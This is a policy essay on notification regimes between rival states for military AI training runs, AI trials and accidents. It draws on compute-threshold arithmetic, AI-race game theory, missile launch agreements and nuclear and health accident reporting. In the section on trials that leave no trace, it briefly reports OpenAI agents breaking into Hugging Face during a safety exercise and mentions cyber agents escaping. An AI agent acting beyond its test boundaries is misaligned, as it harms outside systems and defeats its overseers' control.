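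Very little of this covers military work. The EU's act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. China's binding duties fall on companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A model the Chinese armed forces trained for their own use would presumably fall outside them. The American state laws regulate companies, not the Pentagon. If a company trains a general model and later sells it to an armed force, the government may know about it as a civilian product. But a training run inside a classified facility would probably not be reported under any of these rules.

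The civilian rules also leave out the purpose of the model, which a foreign defence ministry would want to know. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the usual duties under four headings: notice before a frontier run, physical and computer security, large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Purpose is probably missing because a general-purpose model has no particular one. Two states that wanted to exchange notices about military training would have to create a separate reporting line inside each defence ministry and give the officials who run the channel clearance to read the reports.

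### The arithmetic of a trigger

The simplest trigger for notice is a threshold number of operations in a training run. For example, a run of 10^26 operations might use a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that they achieve 40% of that rate.

- The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
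- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Three such runs fit back to back into one quarter, the reporting interval the US Commerce Department once proposed for developers. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked the department to take extra reports between the regular ones, since quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough. With a million chips, the same run takes less than three days. A notice sent on the first morning might not reach someone able to assess it until the training had finished, so a useful notice has to be due before the run starts.

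The same arithmetic suggests how many notices to expect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If all these chips did nothing but train, and each matched the chips in the example, the world could finish a run of 10^26 about every three and a half hours, and the chips attributed to China could finish one about every two and a half days. In practice many of the chips are serving users, but a threshold that nobody had officially reported crossing in mid-2024 could now trigger frequent notices, far more of them from the American side.

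A state could also avoid the trigger by training in stages. Four stages of 2.5 × 10^25 operations take about a week each on the cluster above, and none reaches the threshold. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total training that goes into one model, however many breaks there are.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Even a carefully written threshold goes out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives better algorithms as one reason, because they let developers reach the same dangerous abilities with less computation. If the computation required halves every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. A state could then train it on the same cluster in under four days, or in 29 days on only 12,500 chips, without having to notify anyone.

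If governments kept lowering the threshold, it would cover more ordinary work. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25, arguing that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A low military threshold would create a similar problem, because each side would have to disclose many routine projects that do not worry the other.

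Later-stage training, usually called post-training, is harder to handle in a military notice. An armed force can take a commercial or freely downloadable model and train it further on classified data, using a small fraction of the original computation. A trigger that also counts the original training would require a notice for every minor adjustment to a large model, while one that counts only the added training would cover hardly any military projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether to count post-training at all. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a separate threshold for it, which seems the better solution.

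The last difficulty is that notice of training doesn't cover the computation used to run a finished model. A model often does better on a hard problem if it works for longer, or if many copies work at once. Suppose the cluster spends March running copies of an existing model to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. It would perform the same 10^26 operations as before, but the state would have no training run to report.

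A numerical threshold can still be useful. Researchers describe training thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. A crude filter does less harm when it triggers a notice than when it triggers a ban, because a mistake would lead a state to send an unnecessary message or fail to send a useful one, but would not stop a harmless project.

### Other triggers

Some campaigners would add the number of a model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Heim and Koessler note that this number rises with training computation anyway, and that computation is easier to monitor. They found no objective or standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data.

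A trigger can also depend on the developer. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A defence ministry has no AI revenue, so its spending might serve as the trigger instead, although states hide parts of their military budgets.

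Notice could instead be triggered by dangerous abilities, which are closer to what a rival fears. GCSP supports combining a band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations with demonstrated abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Dario Amodei has proposed checkpoints during training that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. A trigger based on abilities does not go out of date when algorithms improve, but nobody knows whether it applies until some of the training is done. The rival would also learn from any notice that the model can now do something dangerous, which the sender may want to hide.

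A less revealing option, based on the 2023 American order, is to report the clusters themselves. Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a yearly list would disclose little that is new, and little about what happens inside them. Two hostile armed forces would probably find it most practical to share a yearly list of clusters and give advance notice of very large training runs, with a separate, lower threshold for post-training.

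### How news of progress can make a race more dangerous

A trigger determines only whether notice of training arrives. The case for communication alone also assumes that this notice does not make the race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this, using a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI.

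Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

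A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, e. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team did the best it could against the others. With *n* teams, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

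- μ ÷ (en) if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- its own capability ÷ (en − e + 1) if each team knows only its own
- its lead over the second-placed team ÷ e if everyone knows everything

Take two states with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.8.

If each state knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability, so the leader's is 0.45. The leader has no reason to change this. As far as it knows, the rival's capability could be anywhere up to 2, so its chance of winning is 45%. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise that chance by 0.01, and since a win is worth 0.45 to the leader, it would gain 0.0045. But the cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the 45% of cases where the leader was going to win anyway, so it would lose the same amount. The leader does win,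 and the risk of disaster is 55%.

If the two states then learn each other's capabilities, the follower sees that it is only slightly behind. It gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to cut safety as far as necessary. With no precautions, its score would be 0.8. The leader can be sure of winning only if its score is at least that high, which leaves it 0.1 for safety. The risk of disaster rises to 90%.

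The formulas give these results for other pairs of states:

| Risk of disaster | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.9, follower 0.8 | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| Leader 0.9, follower 0.1 | 0% | 55% | 20% |
| Leader 2.0, follower 1.9 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Openness helps in this example when the follower has less than half the leader's capability. A follower that weak cannot win, and a leader who knows this can be careful without losing. Openness is still worse on average because of its effect on strong leaders. A state with a capability of 2 that knows nothing about its rival takes no risks, since it is almost certainly ahead. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.9, it abandons nearly all its precautions.

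Less hostility can reverse the result. If enmity falls to 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 0.5, the average risk is 78% when each state knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both. Risk is still lowest when neither state knows even its own capability, but two governments can hardly agree to give up that knowledge.

### When openness helps

In that model the state with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the same structure but gave the state that is behind some chance of winning. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

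exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, a state has little reason to give up safety for a lead. Giving up 0.1 of its safety adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster if it wins, but only two or three points to its chance of winning.

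Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44. Openness was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, and safer when *m* was below 6. As a lead becomes less decisive, two states that know they are level quickly become careful again. States that know only their own capability do so more slowly, because the weak ones still suspect they are behind and keep taking risks.

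Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as a dangerous race that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and by 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

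But by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand such missiles, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth. Better information might have calmed the first years of the race, but it did not end the race.

The researchers use Sputnik as an example of openness making things worse. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States then rushed to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. South Africa, for instance, had no close rival to race against.

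Whether notice of AI training helps therefore depends on what the AI is for. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter enemies, because the loser is only slightly worse off. A model that finds ships in satellite images is similar. The competition to build the most capable general models is different, because many people in both countries believe the winner will gain a great deal of power. A lead in general models is also probably more decisive than it looked in 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, and developers can be more confident that extra effort will pay off.

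A rival that learns it is losing may cut corners, but it may also attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if an AI project would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making a rival's nuclear deterrent useless, a rational rival might sabotage or attack the project before it was complete. The rival might hold back if it believed it could still win the race. So a notice showing that two states are nearly level gives both a reason to skimp on safety, while one showing that they are far apart could give the weaker state a reason to attack. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, likewise found that the danger depends on both hostility and the size of the gap. In their model, a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

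### When rivals can respond to each other

In the first two models, each state chooses once and cannot react to what its rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than the firms' maximum rate of AI development. The risk of disaster begins when AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, *L*.

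If both firms are keeping pace with safety research and one secretly speeds up to the maximum, it gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other notices, where *L* is the delay in noticing and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives the faster firm a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and a one-month delay gives it two weeks' worth. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is low, they race whatever the delay, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even with a long delay.

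This is a good argument for early notice, but the benefit comes from the restraint that notice makes possible, so two states with no intention of slowing down would not get it. Transparency can also backfire among states that are considering stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists assume that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes that temptation.

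### What to put in the notice

These models all concern what a state knows about a rival's capability or progress. A notice of training doesn't have to reveal either, so its effect depends largely on how the two states write it.

The exact size of a training run is the most provocative detail that a notice usually includes, because it reveals the most about how close the two sides are. A broad band, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27", reveals less. The states would have to use the same bands in every notice, because if one gave exact figures only for its small runs, its rival would infer that the others were large.

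Disclosing the dates and places of training is mostly harmless for ordinary military projects, and it gives a rival an innocent explanation for a sudden burst of activity at a data centre. But if the rival sees the project as a threat to its survival, it can use the same details to decide where to attack and by when. However it is worded, such a notice is not safe to send unless the rival also has some reason to think that it will not be left helpless.

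A statement of a model's purpose reassures a rival when the purpose is narrow and mundane. It is less reassuring for a general-purpose model, which could be used both to sort satellite images and to attack networks. The rival has little reason to believe the statement if the sender would have written the same thing whether or not it planned attacks.

Safety tests are the most useful thing to include in a notice of training. One of the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) two aims for engagement between the United States and China is for each country to know more about the other's safety practices. This could also reduce the pressure on states to cut testing to keep up with their rivals.

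Even here, a public commitment to safety can make the leader lose the race. If the leader in the earlier example, where the states have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, publicly binds itself to a safety level of 0.5, its score falls to 0.4. The follower can then win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which lowers the risk of disaster from 90% to about 60%. In a close contest, a state that announces three months of testing tells its rival how long it has to get ahead. The state would do better to name the tests that every model must pass and the office that can stop a model that fails, without disclosing the schedule or the scores.

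## Giving notice of trials

An armed force has to test a new AI system before relying on it, and a rival can see some of those trials. A hundred drones flying in formation near a border look much the same whether their owner is testing them or attacking. Missile tests raised this problem long before AI did, and many states now deal with it by announcing launches in advance. Launch notices are the closest precedent for notice of AI trials because they don't limit which missiles a state can test or how often.

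### The 1988 agreement

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. President Reagan proposed in 1982 that they give notice of all tests of long-range missiles, wherever the missiles were heading, but the Soviets would discuss this only as part of a treaty on the weapons themselves. They dropped that condition in May 1988, a few months after the two countries had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and the two foreign ministers signed a separate agreement on 31 May. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum research institute, goes through the agreement's six short articles.

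The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. For example, it covers the unarmed Minuteman III that the United States launched from Vandenberg in California on 3 March 2026, which carried two re-entry vehicles, the parts that would hold warheads (C4 Defence, 2026).

1. At least 24 hours ahead, American officials send Moscow the planned date, the launch area, and the coordinates of the area or areas where the re-entry vehicles will come down.
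2. The message goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals.
3. If bad weather delays the launch by two days, nobody has to send anything more, because the notice stays valid for four days.
4. Russian satellites and radars detect the launch, and officers compare what they see with the notice.

The Americans do not have to explain the purpose of the test or report its result. For a launch at sea, they need only give the general area, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The START treaty of 1991 added the type of missile to the notice and gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. The telemetry rules lapsed in 2009, but the basic notice is still in use.

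An attempt to go much further failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share data from their early-warning systems at a joint centre in Moscow, to be staffed by 16 Americans and 19 Russians. They also agreed to announce space launches and the launches of many shorter-range missiles. The two sides quarrelled over funding, liability, taxes and, above all, American missile defence, and the centre never opened.

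### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. When Russia stopped carrying out the treaty three years earlier, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia would keep sending launch notices even though the two sides had suspended data exchanges and inspections under the treaty, Yeni Şafak reported.

The notices seem to have continued after the treaty expired. Alberque and colleagues infer this because neither side has accused the other of stopping. More directly, Ryabkov said that Washington had notified Moscow of the Minuteman test in March, according to C4 Defence. In May the Kremlin said it had notified the United States and other countries before testing its new Sarmat missile, according to TASS's *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests*. In August the Russian foreign ministry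 said the two countries still exchanged such notices, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

All of these statements come from Russian officials, who would like Russia to look reliable. But Ryabkov had no obvious reason to give the Americans undeserved credit. Washington would probably also have complained if Russia had failed to give notice, since it complained loudly that summer when China gave notice late. According to Interfax, Ryabkov has also said that the agreement's future depends partly on American conduct.

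Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The contrast between the 1988 agreement and the Moscow centre fits this conclusion well, but the 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan is a weaker fit. It is also narrow and bilateral, requiring 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, yet each side complains that the other has failed to announce some launches. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India launched by accident in 2022. Because launch notices are mostly confidential, a good record may mean only that nobody has complained in public.

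### The Hague Code and its absentees

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct was meant to make launch notices a worldwide practice. Its 145 member states agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of rocket and the launch window, area and direction. They also exchange yearly outlines of their missile and space programmes. The Code is voluntary, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that it has no clear deadline for notices and no firm definition of the missiles it covers.

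Most members have no long-range missiles to announce, while China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel have not joined. Members have not always complied. Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010. Alberque and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell how well either country complies today.

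China's absence led to a public dispute in 2026. On 6 July a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. China had warned several countries, but the United States said those countries got at most two hours' notice, according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). In August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. They said in their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which Norway's Mission in Geneva published, that notices "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs".

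China replied that it had given notice out of goodwill and was not bound by a code it had never joined, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). The People's Daily editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) cited analysts who suspected that Washington wanted longer notice so it could probe China's military secrets.

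This suspicion is reasonable. A surveillance ship sailing at 20 knots can cover 480 nautical miles in 24 hours but only 40 in two, so a day's warning gives a rival a much better chance of getting its sensors into position. The forty-one countries are right that notice does not stop anyone from developing a missile, but it makes the missile easier to study. Alberque and colleagues think fear of such intelligence-gathering may be one reason China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States.

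China signed a missile launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009, after years of Russian pressure. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only when either country fires them roughly towards the other. China also regularly warns pilots and sailors to keep out of areas where its missiles will come down. These warnings protect bystanders, but they usually leave out what the danger is, so a foreign radar crew learns little from them about what it will see.

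### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the crews at Russia's early-warning radars. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase opened. The rocket came down in the sea, far from Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to a response.

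Norway had given notice in the normal way, but within the Russian government the notice did not get from the officials who received it to the people watching the radar. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it covers only American and Russian strategic missiles.

A notice that has reached the capital may therefore still be useless. Suppose it has to pass through the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and a regional command before it gets to the radar post, and each takes eight hours to deal with it. A notice given 24 hours before a launch would reach the post only as the rocket went up, and one given two hours before would still be in the foreign ministry.

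States could reduce this risk by requiring the radar post itself to confirm that it has received the notice. If no confirmation came, the sender could telephone or postpone the trial. The notice should also describe what the radar will show. The 1995 rocket was larger and flew higher than those Norway had launched before, so even an officer who had heard about a "research rocket" might not have recognised it.

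The state receiving the notice may use AI software to sort radar tracks into harmless and hostile ones, so the notice also has to reach the people who run that software. Setting the software to ignore everything in the announced area would be dangerous, because a hostile state could then hide an attack inside its own exercise. Officers should instead leave the alarms on and use the notice to interpret them.

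### AI trials that a rival can see

Few people seem to have proposed advance notice of AI trials. The incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 comes close, but it covers systems already in service. In a 2024 study, CNAS advised states to build on existing agreements. One candidate is the 2014 US-China memorandum on notifying major military activities. It does not oblige either country to announce anything in particular, according to Alberque and colleagues, but the two could add a page on large exercises with uncrewed systems.

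Exercises with drone swarms or groups of uncrewed boats are the AI trials most like a missile test. A rival can detect the vehicles by radar and compare the place, time and rough number with the notice. But it cannot see how much the software is doing, so a state could announce an ordinary drone exercise and use it to test a new way of choosing targets.

Notice of a drone trial that is visible from across a border can prevent a false alarm even if it conceals whether a person or an AI is flying the drones. The officers on the other side need to know that the drones are not being sent to attack them, and for that purpose it makes little difference who or what is flying them.

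### AI trials that leave no trace

Many other trials produce nothing that a rival could observe and check against a notice. A defence ministry can run a million simulated battles in a data centre, and from outside this looks like any other computing job. It can test a cyber agent, a program that breaks into networks on its own, against a closed copy of a foreign network. It can use a few laptops and recorded data to test a decision aid, such as a program that advises commanders which radar contacts are hostile.

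Russia can detect American long-range missile launches, so if it has received no notice, it knows that no test is due and that any launch is a reason for alarm. It could infer nothing from the absence of a notice if it could not detect launches. The same is true of simulations and closed cyber tests, which a rival cannot detect. A state could announce only the trials it did not mind revealing, and its rival would not know about the others.

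A hidden trial, on the other hand, can be mistaken for an attack only if it has effects outside the test site. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a safety exercise, but the company saw only an intrusion. Similarly, if a decision aid wrongly reports incoming missiles during a trial and an air force scatters its bombers in response, a rival will see the bombers moving without knowing about the trial.

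A sensible rule might be for states to announce a trial if the system has a live connection, meaning that it could reach the open internet, give instructions to real forces or feed into a working missile-warning system. They would not have to announce a simulation with none of these connections. The rule would leave out some trials that a rival would very much want to know about, such as a simulated first strike, but nobody could check a notice of those and few governments would send an honest one.

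Even this trigger would probably not work for cyber agents built to attack. A rival that knew the dates of a trial would strengthen its defences for that period, and might blame the notifying state for every intrusion it found. For such agents, promptly notifying other states after an agent escapes seems more realistic than announcing trials beforehand.

### When the software changes

A missile changes little between the notice and the test, but engineers running an AI trial may change the software every evening to fix faults found that day. Treating every change as a new system that needs 24 hours' notice would stop them from flying the next morning. But if no change required a new notice, a state could announce a swarm that circles over one valley and then load software that sends it along the border.

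The 1988 agreement suggests a way around this. Its notices state where a missile will be launched and where it will come down, but not how it steers. A notice for a swarm could likewise state limits on what the drones will do, such as the area they will stay in, their maximum altitude and whether they carry live weapons. Engineers could then rewrite the software as often as they liked without a new notice, unless they wanted to exceed one of those limits.

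New software might break a limit by mistake. It would help if each drone also carried a simple, separate device that forced it to land when it left the area, and if the engineers did not change that device during the trial.

### A notice for a swarm exercise

The rules between China and India are a useful starting point for notices of trials near a disputed border. Under agreements from 1996 and 2005, each country must give 15 days' notice of exercises involving 5,000 or more troops near the line between them, and the other may ask for clarification. Alberque and colleagues report that each must also announce military aircraft that will come within 10 kilometres of the line, giving their type, number and height and the time and area of the flight.

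The first rule could miss a swarm, because thirty soldiers might be enough to launch more than a hundred drones. The trigger should therefore count aircraft rather than people. For instance, two states might agree to announce any exercise with 50 or more uncrewed aircraft within 50 kilometres of the line. The following notice uses invented figures.

| Field | Entry | Would an army fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
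| Dates and hours | 16–19 May, 06:00 to 18:00 | Yes |
| Area | 20 by 15 km, no closer than 25 km to the line | Yes |
| Aircraft | 100 to 150 small drones | Yes, as a range |
| Height and speed | Below 500 m, no faster than 100 km/h | Yes, for this exercise only |
| Weapons | None live | Yes, if true |
| Drones that leave the area | A separate device makes them land | Probably |
| Contact | Duty officer's telephone number, staffed throughout | Yes |
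| Confirmation | From the radar post across the line, by 14 May | Probably |
| End of exercise | Message within 48 hours | Yes |
| Number of drones per operator | Blank | No |
| Radio frequencies | Blank | No |
| Response to jamming | Blank | No |
| How the swarm chooses targets | Blank | No |

The distance from the line gives both sides time to react. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 25 kilometres, which is long enough for an officer who sees it leave the area to call the number on the notice. The distance also makes the notice partly a rule of conduct. India and Pakistan have a stricter rule for missile tests, which bars the missiles from flying within 40 kilometres of their border.

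An army would refuse to fill in the last four fields because an enemy could use the answers in a war. The number of drones per operator shows how far the army has got with autonomy, and the radio frequencies would help an enemy jam the swarm. The army has most to lose from disclosing how the drones respond to jamming, which is also what its neighbour most needs to know. If they land when they lose contact, an enemy would learn that jamming grounds them all. If they carry on towards their last target, the neighbour has good reason to worry about an exercise near the line. The army might agree to say what the drones will do during this one exercise, since it could set them to behave differently in a war.

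The army may also object to giving 15 days' notice, because its neighbour could use the time to bring up antennas and record the swarm's signals. The states could split the notice into two parts. The dates and area would go out 15 days ahead, to allow time for them to reach the radar posts, and the number of drones and other details would follow a day before the start.

The neighbour, for its part, worries that an announced exercise is good cover for an attack. Alberque and colleagues raise this concern about the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches within one announced window. No wording can remove the danger completely, but the neighbour can keep its forces alert during the exercise and treat any drone outside the announced area or flying after 18:00 as a warning.

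For trials too secret to announce, the states could copy an unusual clause in the agreement between Russia and China, which now lets each country leave two launches a year unannounced. An army could then keep a trial secret without breaking its word or sending a false notice. But a neighbour that saw an unannounced swarm would not know whether it was a permitted exception or the start of an attack. It would be safer to allow exceptions only for trials deep inside a country, far from the disputed line.

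## Giving notice of accidents

The state responsible for an accident can report it only afterwards, when its officials may not know what happened and may have good reasons to say nothing. States have nevertheless accepted duties to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, nuclear power and infectious disease.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | International Health Regulations, 2005 |
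|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | A release of radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | An event that may become an international health emergency |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the government has assessed the event |
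| Penalty for silence | None | None | None |

### Nuclear weapons

The early rule on announcing missile launches was part of a wider agreement on nuclear accidents, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. State Department, 1971). Besides reporting its own accidents, each side must tell the other if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. A state whose weapon is involved in an accident must try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. The two sides send urgent messages over the hotline.

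The state that has the accident judges whether it could lead to war. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers soon established that no radar or satellite had detected anything. The United States apparently did not notify the Soviet Union, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain after newspapers reported the false alarm. The Americans could argue that they had nothing to report because their system had not detected any object. But an adversary would surely want to know about a false alarm of that size.

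Moscow was more forthcoming in October 1986, when an explosion crippled the missile submarine K-219 east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan within about a day that there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. He might have done so even without an agreement, since American aircrews could see the submarine on the surface and the two men were due to meet in Reykjavik the following week.

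### Nuclear power

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station, and that evening Moscow issued a short statement. Five months later states adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a government to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to any state that the accident may affect.

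In autumn 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no state has reported the release. The concentrations were low, so a government could claim that the release did not threaten anyone's safety and did not require notice.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A separate article lets them do so voluntarily, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russian officials at first said radiation was normal, and they never described the weapon.

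### Disease

The health regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough to require notification.

The government has up to 48 hours to assess an outbreak, and the 24 hours begin only when it finishes, so a slow assessment can delay the deadline. The regulations partly make up for this by letting the WHO act on reports from elsewhere and ask the government to confirm them. The government's first reply is due within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked China about it the next day, and Chinese officials replied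 on 3 January. Doctors in Wuhan had reported the first unusual cases to local officials several days before the statement appeared.

### The missile at Mian Channu

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was in the air for less than seven minutes, carried no warhead and killed nobody.

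India and Pakistan already had several relevant agreements, but none quite fitted the case. The 2005 agreement on missile tests covered only ballistic missiles. A 2007 agreement required each country to tell the other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and one from 1991 covered military aircraft that strayed over the border. The two countries also had a hotline between their armies' directors of military operations, which officers used routinely, and another between their foreign secretaries. Pakistan complained that India had used neither hotline.

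- *10 March:* Pakistan's military spokesman announced that a "high-speed flying object" had come from India and asked for an explanation.
- *11 March:* India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired a missile. It expressed regret and ordered an inquiry.
- *12 March:* Pakistan called the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation.
- *15 March:* India's defence minister told parliament that the missile system was safe and that the government was reviewing its procedures.
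- *23 August:* India's air force dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

Press reports at the time said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. If so, Pakistan's own judgement prevented retaliation, two days before India explained anything. Such restraint would have been harder if the missile had killed people or come down during a crisis.

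India could not have given notice during the missile's seven-minute flight, but within an hour it could have said that nobody had ordered the launch, that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming. It could have said this without knowing the cause, which it first described as a malfunction and five months later as human error.

### Why states hide accidents, and why they report them

The people who first know about an accident are often those who will be punished for it. India's three officers lost their careers, and a junior officer in the same position has a strong incentive to delay reporting to headquarters, even if the government has promised to notify its neighbour.

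Accidents also expose weakness. According to *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022), the US Defense Department published a supposedly comprehensive list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents in 1981, and details of hundreds more have come out since the Cold War. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, the navy waited four days before accepting foreign help. All 118 men aboard died, although most of them probably could not have been saved even with earlier help.

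Giving notice can also harm a state's economy. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within three days, Britain, the United States and many European countries announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa complained that they were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly.

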